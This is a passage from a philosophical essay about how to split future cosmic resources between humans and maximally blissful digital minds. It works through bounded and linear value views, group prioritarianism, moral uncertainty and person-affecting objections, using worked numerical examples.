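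However, if each of them already owned half, Paul would have nearly everything he wanted and no reason to give units away, so Hana would have to offer him something else. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) mentions that some groups may care where their resources are or how soon they get them. Hana doesn't mind where her hedonium is, so she could give Paul a few nearby stars in exchange for many distant ones.

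It is less clear how many people are like Paul. Bounded views are attractive partly because linear ones can seem fanatical. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people in and around our solar system. Someone with a linear view would give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise.

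But a bounded view doesn't always make people easy to satisfy. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the curve is almost a straight line, so the view is nearly linear in practice. Paul is easy to satisfy only because his limit applies to what humanity adds. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that few plausible moral views are this easy to satisfy. This is a smaller problem for Shulman and Bostrom's compromise because it relies on what ordinary people want, and a person can be content with one solar system without having a good theory of value.

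People may want different things as they get richer, though. Forethought suggests that some might want to own galaxies as collectors' items, or to have as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. A deal might therefore be easier to reach before people have satisfied their more modest wants.

### When both sides want everything

Suppose Paul is replaced by Priya, who thinks that two flourishing civilizations are always twice as good as one. Priya then loses as much as Hana gains. An even split gives each of them 50%, which is what they could expect from a fight, so a deal only spares them the losses from fighting.

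Hana and Priya might do better by creating something they both value. Forethought gives the example of minds that are both very blissful and very wise. If such minds achieved 70% of the best possible value on each view, Hana and Priya should devote all their resources to them. But stripping down a mind for efficiency makes this compromise less likely. If wisdom requires a human-sized mind and equally intense bliss requires 100,000 times less computation, the wise minds would give Hana only 0.001% of the value she could get from hedonium.

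Two hedonists would agree on how to use resources only if they agreed on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If one thinks that computer chips can feel and the other thinks that only living tissue can, each may think the other's galaxies are wasted. Forethought argues that people with similar linear views may gain less from trade than people with very different views, because they want the same resources for incompatible purposes.

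### Can a theory of welfare protect the human share?

Prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off matter more, doesn't rule out replacing people. If ten digital minds, each a hundred times happier than a human, can live on one human's resources, replacing the human with them still improves the outcome, even if the extra happiness counts for less.

A theory called group prioritarianism applies the same idea to groups. It adds up the welfare in each group, then gives less weight to further gains as a group's total rises. Suppose digital minds turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humans, and the weighting takes the square root of each group's total. If digital minds get *d*% of resources and humans get *h*%, the value is

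√(1,000*d*) + √*h*

With square-root weighting, the best human share of resources is about 0.1%. It falls to about 0.01%, the figure in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, if digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient. But if the weighting uses logarithms, humans should get half however efficient the digital minds are. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, and it is hard to see what could justify one curve over another.

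The result also depends on what counts as a group. With logarithms, an engineer who made a thousand kinds of hedonium could reduce the human share to 1 part in 1,001 if each kind were a separate group. The theory can avoid this if it doesn't imply that a world gets better when it gains a new group. But then it also doesn't imply that adding hedonium to a human world is an improvement, or that the world gets worse when people create a new group by oppressing some of its members.

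### Dividing resources under moral uncertainty

Someone who isn't sure whether Hana or Paul is right could try to satisfy both. Suppose you are only 10% confident in Hana's view and 90% confident in Paul's, and you weight their values accordingly:

0.1 × Hana's value + 0.9 × Paul's value

This is highest when the civilization gets about 95 of the 10,000 units. You would turn 99% of the resources into hedonium while being 90% confident that it was worthless, because on Paul's view, giving the civilization more would add almost no value.

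The calculation assumes that the best outcome on Hana's view matters as much as the best outcome on Paul's. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject comparisons of this kind. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If we give the best possible future a fixed value, a linear view should have counted for less than a billionth as much in choices about a single planet after that discovery, which seems absurd. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give linear views more influence, which would make Paul's share smaller.

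Shulman and Bostrom note that, under some ways of handling moral uncertainty, we should spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if this is probably a mistake. They find it more plausible that we should set aside at least something for existing humans.

### Who would refuse to give hedonium any share?

Some people think morality gives us reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. On a strict version of this person-affecting view, we have no reason to create hedonium, and we have a reason not to if it would harm anyone who already exists. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strict version also gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, so most people would reject it. Weaker versions give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. Some related views require us to make sure the future isn't bad on balance, which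 could be a reason to create enough hedonium to offset suffering elsewhere.

On person-affecting views, the interests of super-beneficiaries count once those beings exist. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that this is a reason never to create beings whose claims would override ours. It is less clear that hedonium would have such claims, since it may have no lasting self.

People who fear that a design meant for bliss could produce agony may also refuse. Suppose Paul puts no limit on how bad suffering can be, and thinks one unit of resources devoted to agony is as bad as his entire ideal civilization is good. If he keeps 10 units and Hana gets 9,990, he should prefer the result to an empty universe only if the chance that all her hedonium is in agony is below about 1 in 10,000. If he already controls everything, giving her even ten units adds a risk without any benefit to him.

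Even a small failure could be worrying. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that on some bounded views, a civilization spread across every reachable star could lose more than half its value because of a single solar system's worth of suffering. Knutsson, like Thisdell, thinks an experience can never be better than neutral, so on his view hedonium has risks but no possible benefit.
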